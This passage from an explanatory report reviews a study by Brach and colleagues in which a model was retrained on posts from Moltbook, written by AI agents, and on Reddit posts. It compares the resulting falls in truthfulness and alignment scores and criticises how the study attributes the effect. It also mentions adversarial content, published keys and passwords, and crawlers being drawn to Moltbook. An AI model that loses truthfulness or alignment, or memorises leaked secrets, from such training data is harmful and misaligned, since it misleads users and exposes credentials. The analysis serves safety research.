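| Moltbook | High | 0.187 | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 0.209 | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 0.213 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 0.214 | 86.9 |

Moltbook posts and Reddit posts by people reduced the model's truthfulness by similar amounts, so the drop is hard to attribute to agents having written the text. At the highest strength, truthfulness fell from 0.366 to 0.187 with Moltbook posts and to 0.214 with Reddit posts. That gap amounts to 22 of the test's 817 questions and could easily be chance. At the lowest strength, Reddit posts did slightly more damage.

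The more likely cause is something the two collections share. It might be the informal and often careless style of social media, or it might be retraining a polished assistant on raw posts of any kind. A third version of the model, trained on carefully edited text, would help distinguish these two explanations. The Reddit comparison is also imperfect, because Brach and colleagues matched the number of posts but not their length.

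The alignment scores don't show an effect specific to Moltbook either. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline to between 70 and 80, but scores fell that far only at medium strength, and at the highest strength the Moltbook model scored almost the same as the original. The Reddit model had the lowest score. Both medium-strength scores are very uncertain, with margins of about 15 points for Moltbook and 17 for Reddit.

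This test used Moltbook's posts unfiltered, which developers would be unlikely to do. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), a study of about half the posts from the first 12 days, found that only 14.1 per cent met its quality standard for further training. It rejected 51.3 per cent as low quality and found adversarial content in 12.8 per cent. The posts that passed such a filter would make up a tiny fraction of a large training set.

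A small fraction can still contain harmful material that average scores would not reveal. Brach and colleagues note that a model might memorize the keys and passwords that agents published. They also found that posts linked to Moltbook more than to any other site, which could lead the programs that collect training data to more Moltbook posts. They did not test whether the retrained model had picked up Moltbook's preoccupations, such as memory loss or lobsters. A simple way to find out would be to compare how often the Moltbook and Reddit versions mention those subjects without prompting.
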